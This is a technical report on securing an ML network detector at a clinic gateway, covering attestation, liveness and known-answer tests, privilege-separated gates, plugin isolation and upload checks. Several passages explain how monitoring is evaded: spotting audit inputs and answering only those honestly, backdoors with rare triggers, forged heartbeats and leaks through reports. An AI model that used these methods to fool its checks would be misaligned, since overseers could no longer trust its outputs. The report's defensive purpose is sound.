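The format doesn't set a minimum level of security. Lundblade and colleagues allow devices to protect the signing key with a TPM or with only simple software defences, and tokens from both kinds of device can look the same. A verifier therefore needs information on how each type of device protects its key before it can assess how trustworthy the signature is.

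### Running the model in a protected area

A TPM records and signs measurements, but the model still runs under the ordinary operating system. In a trusted execution environment, the processor isolates code and data so that even the operating system can't read or change them.

In *GUARANTEE*, Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) put a whole model inside a realm, an isolated virtual machine created by Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, a design for larger processors. The provider sends its model to the realm only after the realm has passed attestation. No suitable board was available at the time, so they tested a 16 MB image-recognition model on a simulator. Each inference took 361.6 million instructions in a realm, about 1.6 times the 222.2 million it took in an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator doesn't measure time accurately, so the slowdown on a real chip could differ.

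The prototype left out attestation because the simulator lacked the security module that signs the report. It also exchanged inputs and outputs through a folder that the operating system could change, so an attacker with root access to a device built this way could replace a score of 0.12 with 0.87 after the model had computed it.

Microcontrollers are too small for realms. Some have TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a secure world for keys and critical code and a normal world for everything else. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) proposes two tokens for these chips: one describing the device, signed with the chip maker's key, and one describing the model, signed with the device maker's key. Because the tokens are separate, the claims about the model can change without anyone modifying the chip maker's attestation code. The model token includes a hash of the device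 token, so an attacker can't combine a clean device's token with a model token from another device.

Producing both tokens, which totaled 1,084 bytes, took at best 27.8 milliseconds. But that was with a model digest computed when the device was set up, so the token shows which model the maker installed, not which one is there now. Producing tokens that also described the model's layers took up to about six times as long as an inference.

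Even a fresh digest may not prove which model is loaded. The normal-world program that runs the model also answers attestation requests. The chip checks this program at startup, but an attacker who hijacks it later could probably still answer with the hash of a clean copy of the approved model. The paper's security analysis covers attacks on the connection but not this one.

### Signing each result

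*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) closes much of this gap by attesting each result instead of the installed model. It also uses TrustZone-M. The inference code stays in the normal world, but the secure world controls when it can run and locks its memory the rest of the time.

1. The provider installs the model and the code that reads the sensor and runs the model. The secure world stores a hash that covers both.
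2. At the start of a session, the secure world checks the code and model against that hash and locks their memory.
3. A user sends a signed request with a counter that must be higher than the last one.
4. The secure world switches off interrupts, so no other software can cut in, and runs the code from start to finish.
5. It erases the working memory, locks the code and model again, and signs a proof.

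The signature covers the code, the model's identifier, the settings in the request, the output and the counter. If a hijacked program changes a signed value from 0.12 to 0.87, the proof no longer matches. Leaving the raw sensor data out of the proof protects privacy, but the verifier must trust that the approved code read the real sensor.

The tests used a 76 KB image classifier on a microcontroller running at 110 MHz. Isolation added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference, which took 1,161.76 milliseconds with it and 1,160.93 without. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues don't count this as overhead because any design with signed results would need to sign them.

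The slowdown is considerably larger when compared with an unprotected device, because both versions also check the user's signature on every request. A separate operation that does little more than check one signature took 457 milliseconds, so the model alone may need only about 700 milliseconds. On that estimate, a requested and signed result takes roughly twice as long as inference alone. Kiri and colleagues suggest replacing some of the signatures with faster shared-key methods and covering several readings with one proof, but they have not yet built either. With 30 readings per proof, signing would take less than 8 milliseconds per reading.

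Switching off interrupts is a bigger problem for a network detector, because the chip can't respond to anything else for over a second and could lose some incoming packets. The design suits a sensor that takes one reading at a time much better than it suits the clinic's gateway.

The design adds 1,523 lines of code to the secure world, compared with 34,865 if the inference code ran there too. In the experiments it blocked every attack tried, including reading the protected part of the model from the normal world, replaying an old request and exceeding the permitted number of inferences, but each kind of attack was tested only once. Kiri and colleagues assume that the code in the secure world has no vulnerabilities and that the provider is honest. They exclude denial of service and physical attacks. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the inference code, the secure world stays safe but the results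 may be false.

### Flaws, physical attacks and missing hardware

A quote can't reveal flaws in an approved kernel, such as the 948 described earlier. Attestation still helps with known flaws, because the vendor can remove the vulnerable kernel from its approved list and see which gateways still run it. It also makes a lasting takeover through an unknown flaw harder. An attacker who exploits the running kernel loses control at the next restart unless they change something on disk, and if they change a measured file, the next quote will reveal it. They can still break in again by the same route. A small trusted computing base reduces this risk, which is the main attraction of the microcontroller design.

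Attackers have also broken trusted hardware. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky reported that, after six months of work, he had extracted secrets from a TPM by probing the chip's internal wiring. Kiri and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on TrustZone-M by glitching, which means briefly disturbing a chip to cause an error. The attack used several glitches to defeat the chips' protections against glitching.

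Such attacks require physical access to the device, which someone who breaks in over the internet doesn't have. If every device has its own key, an attacker who opens one chip can impersonate only that device, and the vendor can revoke its key. These points are reassuring for a gateway in a locked cupboard, but much less so for a camera on an outside wall or a device whose owner has a reason to cheat.

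Many edge devices don't have the hardware needed for attestation. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* lists the NXP LPC800, Microchip PIC32 and Atmel SAM D microcontrollers as lacking an unchangeable first boot stage that supports secure boot. Arm's Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3 processors don't have TrustZone. Adding a TPM to an existing board helps only if the startup firmware sends it measurements.

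At the clinic, only the gateway needs attestation, because it alone runs the detector and it treats traffic from the camera and the patient monitor as untrusted. Windows 11 requires a TPM, so a gateway built from recent PC hardware will probably have one. On a gateway without a TPM, the gate can sign its measurements with a key in a file that only it can read. Attackers 2 and 3 can't forge that signature as long as the kernel prevents them from reading the file, but attackers 4 and 5 can.

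## Liveness checks: is the approved model running and answering now?

The clinic's gateway could pass attestation at 02:00 and still miss the camera's scan at 02:14, because the adapter froze in between. Liveness checks are meant to catch this. Engineers use the word "live" for four different properties, and each needs its own test:

| Property | Test | At the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The process exists | Process supervision | The service manager restarts `adapter` if it exits |
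| It responds | Heartbeat with a timeout | `adapter` sends the gate a short message every ten seconds |
| The response is fresh | Nonce challenge | The gate sends a random value, and `adapter` must return a MAC over it |
| The response comes from the approved model | Known-answer test | The gate sends stored features and compares the score with a recorded one |

### How the tests work

On most Linux systems, the service manager is systemd, which detects when the adapter exits and can also require regular heartbeat messages from it. According to the manual page *sd_watchdog_enabled(3)*, systemd usually terminates a service that sends no heartbeat within a set time, and the service should send one at intervals of half that time. The adapter should send its heartbeats from the loop that runs the model, because a separate thread would keep sending them even when that loop is stuck.

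In a nonce challenge, the gate sends a random value, and the adapter has perhaps a second to return its HMAC, computed with `request.key`. As in attestation, this shows only that the reply is new, and the score in it may still be old.

For a known-answer test, the vendor runs the approved model on a set of inputs before release and records the scores. The gate later sends some of these inputs to the adapter. The gate should check the adapter's decisions as well as its scores, because setting the threshold to 1.0 can change the decisions while leaving every score correct.

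An unchanged model doesn't always give exactly the recorded score. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that none of the setups it measured was bit-for-bit reproducible. PyTorch's results varied with the number of inputs processed together, and ONNX Runtime's varied between processor architectures. The gate can accept a small difference, such as 0.001, or the vendor can record the scores on the same type of gateway with the same runtime.

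### Five hard cases

| Case | Supervision | Heartbeat | Nonce challenge | Known-answer test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The process exists but is suspended | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The adapter answers heartbeats without calling the model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, unless the adapter has stored the answers |
| A stub returns "benign" for everything | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if a test input is malicious |
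| Someone replays old heartbeats after the adapter stops | Catches it if the process has exited | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the inputs are new or the reply includes a nonce |
| A healthy model receives no data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A suspended process keeps its memory and its place in the process list, so the service manager reports it as running. The kernel can also keep accepting connections to its port for a while. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server programs, a TCP check succeeds whenever the port is open (*Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*), so a frozen adapter could pass it.

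A fault similar to the stub has occurred by accident. Cloudflare (2025) reports that during its November outage, its newer proxy software returned errors, while the older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would therefore have turned away many legitimate visitors. A test set containing only bots would have missed this fault, just as one containing only harmless traffic misses the "benign" stub, so the clinic needs test inputs on both sides of the threshold.

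An adapter can also replay scores instead of heartbeats by returning the result for an earlier input. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) tries to detect this without trusting the device. It trains a small network to predict a short fingerprint of the model's output from the input, so that an output belonging to a different input would usually fail to match. On one image classifier, the check rated a random result more suspicious than a genuine one 98% of the time, but a replayed result only 88% of the time, which is too unreliable for judging single decisions.

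A healthy model that receives no data passes all four tests, because the gate sends its test inputs straight to the adapter. If `capture` has crashed, the model will still score the test inputs correctly but won't receive the camera's packets. The gate should therefore also track the age of the newest real input. An end-to-end test can check the whole path by having a spare device on the network make a harmless burst of connection attempts every hour. The gate raises an alarm if no request about that device arrives within 20 seconds.

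### How many known answers are enough?

Suppose an altered model gives a different answer from the approved one on a fraction *p* of inputs. A randomly drawn test misses the change with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *k* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching it is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Smaller changes need many more tests:

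| *p* | Chance that 10 tests catch the change | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 89% | 14 | 21 |
| 0.07 | 52% | 42 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) reports *p* for 270 image classifiers altered in ways that included backdoors, flipped bits, retraining and quantization. On ordinary images, the altered models changed their label 7.1% of the time on average, so ten ordinary images would catch about half of them at best. The true figure is probably lower, because *p* varies between alterations. For example, if half of all altered models have *p* = 0.4 and the other half have *p* = 0, the average is 0.2, but ten tests catch only about 50% of them, compared with 89% if every model had *p* = 0.2.

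The formula also requires new inputs each time. A gate that sends the same ten inputs every minute runs 600 tests an hour, but an altered model that passes once will pass every time.

A backdoor with a rare trigger makes *p* very small. If one input in a million contains the trigger, it takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of catching the backdoor.

Comparing scores instead of labels helps detect changes to the weights, since most changes shift many scores slightly without moving them across the threshold. It doesn't help detect a backdoor that leaves the scores for ordinary inputs unchanged.

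Known-answer tests work best against random hardware faults, because a hostile adapter can detect a test and give correct outputs until it is over. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a method that periodically runs two test inputs through an AI accelerator. The correct result in every column is 0 for one input and −1 for the other. In binary, these are all zeros and all ones, so an output bit stuck at either value produces a wrong result in one of the two tests.

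### PublicCheck and its successors

Researchers have tried to raise *p* by crafting inputs that react strongly to any change in the model. *VerIDeep* (2018) reported catching over 99% of attacks with fewer than ten queries. Four years later, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, extended the idea to cloud providers that may be dishonest:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, compresses a sample image.
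2. The method adds noise to the compressed version until the approved model changes its label for the rebuilt image.
3. It rebuilds many images close to that point and keeps those that look natural.
4. A trusted server records the approved model's label for each.
5. A customer sends a few of these images to the cloud service. One wrong label means that someone has altered the model.

Each set of images is used only once so that the provider can't learn the answers. In tests of three kinds of backdoor attack and a form of compression, five images detected every altered model. Randomly chosen images detected only 10–20% of the backdoored models. Checking five images took less than a second.

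*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for inputs near especially steep boundaries between labels, where a small change to the model has a large effect. Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on their altered models, and the crafted inputs changed label more often than ordinary images did. PublicCheck's inputs changed label 29.4% of the time, so five of them would catch at most 82% of those models on average. The earlier perfect score therefore doesn't hold for a wider range of alterations.

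PublicCheck also works only if the provider cannot tell its images from ordinary ones. Hoque and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal values, its outputs and simple image statistics. It recognised 98.1% of PublicCheck's images and wrongly flagged 1.0% of ordinary ones. A dishonest provider can answer the recognised images with a saved copy of the approved model and all other images with the altered model.

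The last two columns below apply the formula above to the measured rates, for a 95% chance of at least one wrong label:

| Test inputs | Label changes | Label changes after the provider's filter | Tests needed | Tests needed after the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDBF | 49.4% | At most 0.002% | 5 | Over 130,000 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 9 | 778 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 41 | 42 |

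Ordinary images are much better against a provider that knows the method, partly because more sensitive tests are unavoidably easier to detect. A provider can make its own altered model, run every query through both models, and treat a query as a test if the labels differ. With PublicCheck, this rule would recognise 29.4% of the tests and wrongly flag 7.1% of ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues designed less conspicuous tests, but these changed label only 7.2% of the time, about as often as ordinary images.

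Keeping the method secret helps somewhat. When the researchers trained the classifier on four other methods, it recognised only 54% of PublicCheck's images.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, test language models with prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can alter which word is more likely. They checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days, with up to five prompts and three answers to each, and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in a provider's public change log. The method needs few queries and is good at finding unannounced updates, but a provider trying to hide one could probably learn to recognise such prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that resellers of model access may send suspected tests to the advertised model. The paper's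 own test examines only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a substituted model from the right one with an undisclosed tool or search function added.

### When the adapter recognises the tests

If the gate is careless, an adapter can spot tests more easily than a cloud provider could. The tests may come from the gate instead of `flowstats`, or repeat the same twelve numbers. The gate should draw its tests from a large pool of real recorded traffic, never repeat them, and send them through the same channel as live data. Even at 300 milliseconds per inference, 41 tests take about 12 seconds of computation, which the gate can spread over an hour.

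A hijacked adapter may still pass all of these liveness checks. It holds `request.key`, so it can send valid heartbeats and answer nonce challenges, and it can run the approved model for every device except the patient monitor.

A stronger check uses live decisions as the tests. A separate trusted process takes the features directly from `flowstats` and recomputes one randomly chosen score in 20 with its own copy of the approved model. The selection is hidden from the adapter. If the adapter falsifies 50 scores, the check has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching at least one, but the chance is only 5% if it falsifies a single score. The clinic also has to trust a second copy of the software that runs the model.

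*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit in which the provider answers a large set of candidate inputs and the auditor uses cryptography to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. This prevents the provider from preparing for particular tests. But an adapter that recognised the whole candidate set could answer all of it with the approved model, so the set used at the clinic would have to include live traffic.

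### How long to wait for a heartbeat

A short timeout catches failures quickly but also raises alarms about an adapter that is merely slow. Suppose a heartbeat is due every *h* seconds, the gate waits *t* seconds for each, and it raises an alarm after *m* misses in a row. A failure then goes unnoticed for at most *mh* + *t* seconds, and for (*m* − ½)*h* + *t* on average. If a healthy adapter misses a fraction *q* of its heartbeats at random, the gate raises about 86,400*qᵐ*/*h* false alarms a day. With *h* = 10, *t* = 1 and *q* = 1%, the results are:

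| Misses before an alarm | False alarms | Average time unnoticed | Longest time unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86 a day | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | About one a day | 16 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 3 | One every four months | 26 seconds | 31 seconds |

Kubernetes uses the settings in the last row by default. They would suit the clinic, because the camera can send only 77.5 megabytes in 31 seconds, even at full speed. However, missed heartbeats tend to cluster, because a gateway too busy to send one is likely to miss the next as well. False alarms will therefore be more frequent in practice than the table shows.

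If attacker 1 floods the gateway until the adapter falls behind, the service manager may kill a working detector during the attack. The Kubernetes documentation warns that badly configured liveness checks can restart programs under heavy load and increase the load on the rest. The clinic should limit the number of automatic restarts and reserve some processor time for the adapter.

### What to do about a silent detector

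After three missed heartbeats, the gate should raise an alarm and have the adapter restarted. The gate also needs a rule for handling the adapter's requests until the adapter passes a nonce challenge and a known-answer test.

Failing closed when the heartbeats stop loses very little, because a frozen adapter sends no requests and one that sends requests without heartbeats is faulty at best. The argument for failing open is that such a request may still be genuine, and the validated limits restrict the damage from a false one.

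The harder decision is whether a gateway should block or keep forwarding traffic while its detector is down. Network engineers say the gateway fails closed if it blocks the traffic and fails open if it forwards it.

Blocking is attractive because without it, anyone who can crash the detector can disable the defence. If the adapter fails at 02:14 and nobody responds until staff arrive at 08:00, the hijacked camera can send about 52 gigabytes at full speed. If the attacker is copying patient records from a reception computer, even a few minutes' delay matters.

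But blocking would cut the clinic off whenever the adapter had a bug, and an attacker who could crash the detector could take the clinic offline. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* recorded service failures at 759 US hospitals during the outage. Many of the affected services were not clinical or could not be classified, but the study shows how far a fault in security software can spread into healthcare.

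Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that it should not have dropped traffic by default when its bot detector failed. By May 2026, it had adopted a policy of keeping the last working configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". Otherwise, its systems fail open or closed depending on the service, and the bot detector fails open. That makes sense for a company whose customers mainly want their websites to stay up, but a clinic also has to worry about what leaves its network.

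Separate rules for the clinic's devices would work better than a single rule for all traffic, because the devices have different needs. While the detector isn't responding, the patient monitor and the reception computers should stay connected. The camera can be limited to its recorder and the time server. A permanent limit might stop it from fetching updates from its maker, but limiting it for a night does no harm. The administrator should approve these defaults in advance, so that the gate can apply them without the adapter.

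The gate should also keep any slowdown already in force. Otherwise, if the adapter crashes at 02:20, the camera's slowdown would expire at 02:24 with no detector running to renew it. None of this protects against a hijacked reception computer, which stays online and unwatched, so the alarm has to reach someone who can respond at night.

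## A trusted gate between the adapter and the upload

A hijacked adapter can pass every liveness check and still send the gate a request to slow the patient monitor. The gate therefore has to treat the adapter as hostile and limit the damage it can do.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

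- It checks every access, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, was not secure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

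Anderson treats any program that has to bypass the monitor as part of the security mechanism and holds it to the same standards. At the clinic, this would apply to any script that edits the firewall's table directly.

### Three rules for the gate

The gate can check every upload only if no other program can upload. On Linux, a process needs a privilege called `CAP_NET_ADMIN` to change the firewall's table, so the clinic gives that privilege to `gate` and withholds it from `adapter`. Only the gate should hold the credentials for the vendor's server, and the adapter should have no network access, or it could send data out by itself. If the gate starts the adapter while connected to the server, the adapter may inherit the open connection and be able to use it without credentials.

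To resist tampering, the gate should run as a separate process, because the kernel keeps the memory of different processes apart. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) calls this approach privilege separation and describes its use in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. An unprivileged worker deals with the person logging in, and a small privileged monitor does the few things that need special rights. The split protected against known flaws in earlier versions, including some found only after the developers built it.

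According to MIT CSAIL's lecture notes on OpenSSH, the monitor is designed on the assumption that an attacker controls the worker, and it accepts only a fixed list of operations. The worker can request some operations, such as signing with the server's private key, only once, and can have a password checked only after supplying a valid username. The clinic's gate could likewise accept only heartbeats and test answers from a newly started adapter, then also accept slowdown requests once the adapter has passed a known-answer test. It should never load plugins, or take settings or file paths from the adapter.

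To stay small, the gate should parse a single strict format with fixed fields and reject anything else instead of repairing it. rfxn's *security model* describes a server-defence tool that restricts an AI model in this way. The model can only produce records that name an operation and its arguments, not shell commands, and the tool checks each record against a schema before acting on it.

The gate's output needs the same care. If the gate controls the firewall by writing lines of text for another program, a device name that contains a line break can become a second command. Isidoro Román found that version 7.17 of the firewall tool `ipset` rejected one malicious input of this general kind while version 7.19 accepted it, so a developer who tested only with 7.17 would have missed the flaw. To prevent this, the gate should check every value against a list of permitted characters before passing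 it on.

The gate should add too little delay to justify skipping it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway for AI agents took 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision, including two encrypted database writes. By comparison, the clinic's detector waits ten seconds for each traffic summary.

A gate that follows all three rules can still enforce a bad policy. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) includes the hand-written list of forbidden actions in the trusted computing base and points out that verifying the enforcement code can't reveal an error in that list. If `devices.json` lists the patient monitor's address as the camera's, a gate that works correctly will slow the monitor.

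### Digests the gate must compute itself

The gate can't rely on a model digest that the adapter puts in its requests, for the same reason that the vendor's server can't rely on one that a gateway reports. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for fraud detection, in which the server that runs the model signs each result together with the model's hash. The paper concedes that a compromised server could run a different model, but says that this would create a detectable discrepancy if the attacker can't forge the registered hash. However, the attacker can avoid the discrepancy by copying the registered hash into the signed results.

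The gate should use the digest that it computed when it handed the model to the adapter. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) puts its check in the right place, before the AI agent runs. Its monitor compares the agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions, though only in a simulation and only once, when a request first enters the system.

The gate also has to hash the report it sends. As with the model file, it should work from its own copy so the adapter can't change the report between hashing and sending.

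A private copy isn't enough if two programs interpret the same bytes differently. Some JSON parsers accept a record that names the device twice, first as `camera-02` and then as `monitor-01`. If the gate uses the first name and the server uses the last, the gate approves a report about the camera and the server records one about the patient monitor. To avoid this, the gate can write a new message from the fields it has checked:

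```
raw = read_request(max_bytes=512)      # the gate's own copy
if not mac_is_valid(raw): refuse()
fields = parse_strict(raw)             # refuses repeated or unknown fields
if not within_limits(fields): refuse()
message = write_message(fields, model_digest)   # digest from the gate's own check
write_log(sha256(message))
send(message)
```

### Which model produced the decision?

These checks establish which model the gate gave the adapter, that someone with `request.key` made the request, and exactly what the gate sent. The adapter could still have reported something other than the model's real score. To rule that out, the clinic has to move inference out of the adapter.

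The gate could start another process, `infer`, and give it the verified model. `infer` needs no keys, network access or permission to write files. It returns each score directly to the gate, which refuses to slow a device whose score is below the threshold. The features should come directly from `flowstats`. Otherwise, the adapter could submit the camera's features under the patient monitor's name and obtain a genuine score of 0.87.

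| Where the model runs | What the gate knows about a score | What this relies on, besides the gate and kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the adapter | The adapter reported it | The adapter |
| In `infer`, with features from the adapter | The approved model produced it from some input | `infer` and the runtime |
| In `infer`, with features from `flowstats` | The approved model produced it from features recorded for that device | `infer`, the runtime, `flowstats` and `capture` |

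The third arrangement gives the best evidence but relies on the most software. If the runtime has a flaw, hostile traffic might take over `infer` and falsify scores, but `infer` still can't change the firewall.

A confidential virtual machine, such as the Arm realm described earlier, also protects inference from a compromised host kernel. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader for such a machine. The loader requires the set of files to match an approved manifest, hashes each file in memory, and builds the model from those same bytes without reopening the files.

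*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) extends the evidence to individual outputs. A monitor inside the virtual machine records the user's input, authorises only the operation the user requested, enforces its rules during execution and produces an attestation afterwards. It tracks the conditions for a valid proof in four flags that only it can write. The approach relies on Intel TDX, a feature of server processors, so it suits a larger site better than the clinic.

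### aRGus and its plugins

aRGus is an open-source network detector that Isidoro Román built for hospitals, schools and small organisations. It runs on hardware costing $150–200 and blocks attackers' addresses at the firewall. In a replay of botnet traffic from 2011, it caught all 646 malicious connections in the test set with two false alarms. A later analysis of the same botnet showed that fixed rules were doing the work. The machine-learning model gave the connections that aRGus flagged an average score of only 0.07.

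Developers can add plugins to aRGus, including new classifiers. Isidoro Román treats these plugins as untrusted and leaves the final blocking decision to the core program. The core copies a message's read-only fields before calling a plugin, then compares the fields with the copy byte by byte afterwards. The interface also gives plugins no access to keys.

These measures can catch a plugin's mistakes, but they can't contain a hostile plugin. aRGus loads plugins with `dlopen`, a function that puts a library inside the calling process, where nothing separates its memory from the core's. happyDomain's *checkers*, the documentation for another program that loads plugins into its own process, warns that they run with the program's privileges. A hostile aRGus plugin could:

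- run code as soon as the core loads it, before the first comparison
- change a read-only field and restore it before returning
- alter the core's copy to match a changed field
- search the process's memory for keys
- start a thread that continues after the comparison

aRGus also loads plugins into the component that edits the firewall. A hostile plugin there could change the rules itself, whatever the core decides. The integration test that Isidoro Román describes calls a plugin and checks the message afterwards, so it wouldn't reveal changes elsewhere in memory.

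Plugin signatures help against attacker 2, who can't sign a malicious plugin, but not against a signed plugin with an exploitable bug. Isidoro Román also describes a hardened version that uses AppArmor, a Linux tool for restricting what a process may do, but a plugin would still have all the permissions of the process that loads it.

A malicious classifier may be able to do harm without tampering with memory. aRGus takes the higher of two scores, one from its fixed rules and one from its model, and blocks the source address if that score reaches a threshold. A classifier that always returns 1.0 could therefore get any address blocked. The paper's response rule makes no exception for critical devices, and each block lasts for the whole session. Keeping the final decision in the core adds little protection if the core simply acts on the plugin's score.

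Running each plugin in its own process would fix the memory problem, and aRGus's main components already run separately and exchange messages. But passing messages between processes would probably exceed the project's target of 2 microseconds per classification, which one plugin now meets at 1.986 microseconds. That target is stricter than detection requires. At 20 microseconds per classification, a plugin could still classify 50,000 connections a second, more than the 40,467 in the whole of one of the project's test recordings.

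### PocketAgents and its dispatcher

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) puts a deterministic gate between a language model and a network. When a sensor raises an alarm, a trusted program called the dispatcher prompts the model to investigate. The model can make a limited number of read-only queries and must finish with a report in a fixed format. A manifest lists the fields the report needs and the actions it may request. If the report meets these requirements and confirms an attack, the dispatcher has the target blocked.

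The researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network. They sorted the results into these classes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid block | The dispatcher accepted the report and blocked the target | 13 |
| No action | The report was valid but did not confirm an attack | 1 |
| Schema failure | The final response contained no valid report | 4 |
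| Unsupported action | The report requested an action outside the manifest | 0 |
| Budget exhausted | The model ran out of queries or time | 0 |
| Ungrounded | The target did not appear in the data that the model had seen | 0, checked only after the trials |

In the 13 trials with a block, the attack infected one computer and stole no files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the dispatcher first prompted the model. In the other five trials, the attack infected seven computers and stole four files.

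Four of the five failures therefore came from the strict format. In one of them, the model produced eight reports during its investigation but included none in its final response. Barbieri and colleagues reject earlier reports because the model may since have reached a different conclusion. That is reasonable, but the dispatcher could at least prompt the model to resend its conclusion in the right format. The failures also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, and the much older GPT-4o mini succeeded in two of six.

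The experiment shows that such a gate can work quickly enough to stop an attack, but it barely tests the gate's ability to reject a bad action. No model requested a forbidden action, and every block targeted the attacker's server. All trials included an attack, so they can't show how often the system would block harmless traffic.

The check for ungrounded targets would also miss some harmful blocks. In one trial, the same address hosted the attacker's control server on port 8888 and a legitimate monitoring service on port 9200. The model chose the right port, but both ports appeared in the data it had seen, so a request to block the monitoring service would also have passed the check. To prevent that, the dispatcher needs a list of services it must never block.

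### The closest match to the full design

No published product or paper appears to combine a pinned digest, a liveness check on the adapter and validation of each decision before upload. The documentation page *Threat Model* comes closest, describing a runtime that controls which tools AI agents may use. Agents connect through programs that the documentation also calls adapters and treats as untrusted. An adapter can only submit a request, and the runtime executes it or returns a refusal.

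The runtime compares the agent's digest with the published one and verifies the signature on its policy. It refuses everything if it has no valid policy, but keeps using its stored policy if it loses contact with the control server. The developers use an automated test to check that an adapter can't override a refusal.

*Threat Model* lists no liveness check. The runtime computes the paper's "behavioral fingerprint" from a configuration record, so the fingerprint would stay the same if the agent froze. The caller also supplies the prompt hash, so the hash is only the adapter's own report. A designer could add a liveness check by making the runtime refuse requests from any adapter that hasn't answered a recent nonce challenge.

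AgentGuard, which scores messages between AI agents for risk, has a narrower version of the pin. Its code includes an error for an ONNX model whose hash differs from the pinned value. But like Modelstamp, it checks the model inside the program that runs it, so the check doesn't protect against attacker 3.

### Uploads to a central server

If the gate sends reports to the vendor's server, a hijacked adapter can use them to leak the clinic's data or to mislead the vendor. *Glimmers* (Lie and Maniatis, 2017) proposes a small trusted component on the user's device that checks data before it leaves. The component runs in an area that the processor protects, discards the private data after checking it, and signs only what passes. The paper is a design proposal without measurements.

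To limit leaks, Lie and Maniatis suggest a public message format with as little room for data as possible. In their example, a component that detects automated web visitors sends only one bit, human or not, plus a signature and the response to a challenge. The clinic's gate could allow seven messages: "nothing to report", or one of three device types with a slowdown of either 60 or 600 seconds. If the gate sends exactly one message every hour, the timing carries no information. Each message can then leak at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. At 67 bits a day, a hijacked adapter would need about four months to leak a kilobyte.

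The gate should create every random-looking field itself. For example, Isidoro Román plans to pool traffic records from many sites and replace identifying fields with keyed hashes. If the adapter supplied the hashes, it could replace a full SHA-256 hash with 32 bytes of stolen data, and 32 reports would be enough to leak a kilobyte.

Removing private details from free text or images offers weaker protection. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) describes a component that removes personal data from screenshots and instructions before they reach an AI model in the cloud. The paper assumes that the user's device is not compromised and leaves side-channel leaks out of scope. The component also can't undo an upload that the cloud service has already received.

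False reports are harder to stop than leaks. Lie and Maniatis give the example of a phone keyboard that contributes word statistics to a shared model. Each value should be between 0 and 1, but a malicious user submits 538 to make a favourite phrase look popular. A range check catches this, but not a false value of 0.9. Catching the false 0.9 requires independent evidence, such as a record of what the user typed. The clinic's gate could similarly compare a report of 340 connection attempts with the kernel's packet counts.

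The gate has to make these checks before it hides individual values from the server. Suppose three clinics detected 4, 0 and 7 attacks, and a trusted service gives them the secret numbers 120, −75 and −45, which add up to zero. The clinics add these to their counts and send 124, −75 and −38. The vendor can add the results to get the correct total of 11 without learning any clinic's count. But if a hijacked adapter reports 5,000 attacks instead of 4, the vendor can't tell which clinic is responsible. The method also fails if a clinic goes offline, because without the third clinic's number the total would be 49 instead of 4.

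The server should also run its own checks. EdgeSentry, a system for signed records from edge devices, verifies each record's signature, sequence number and link to the previous record's hash. These checks reveal altered, missing or reordered records, but not a record that was false when the device signed it. EdgeSentry's planned format includes a hash of the model's weights, which is useful only if a trusted component computes it.

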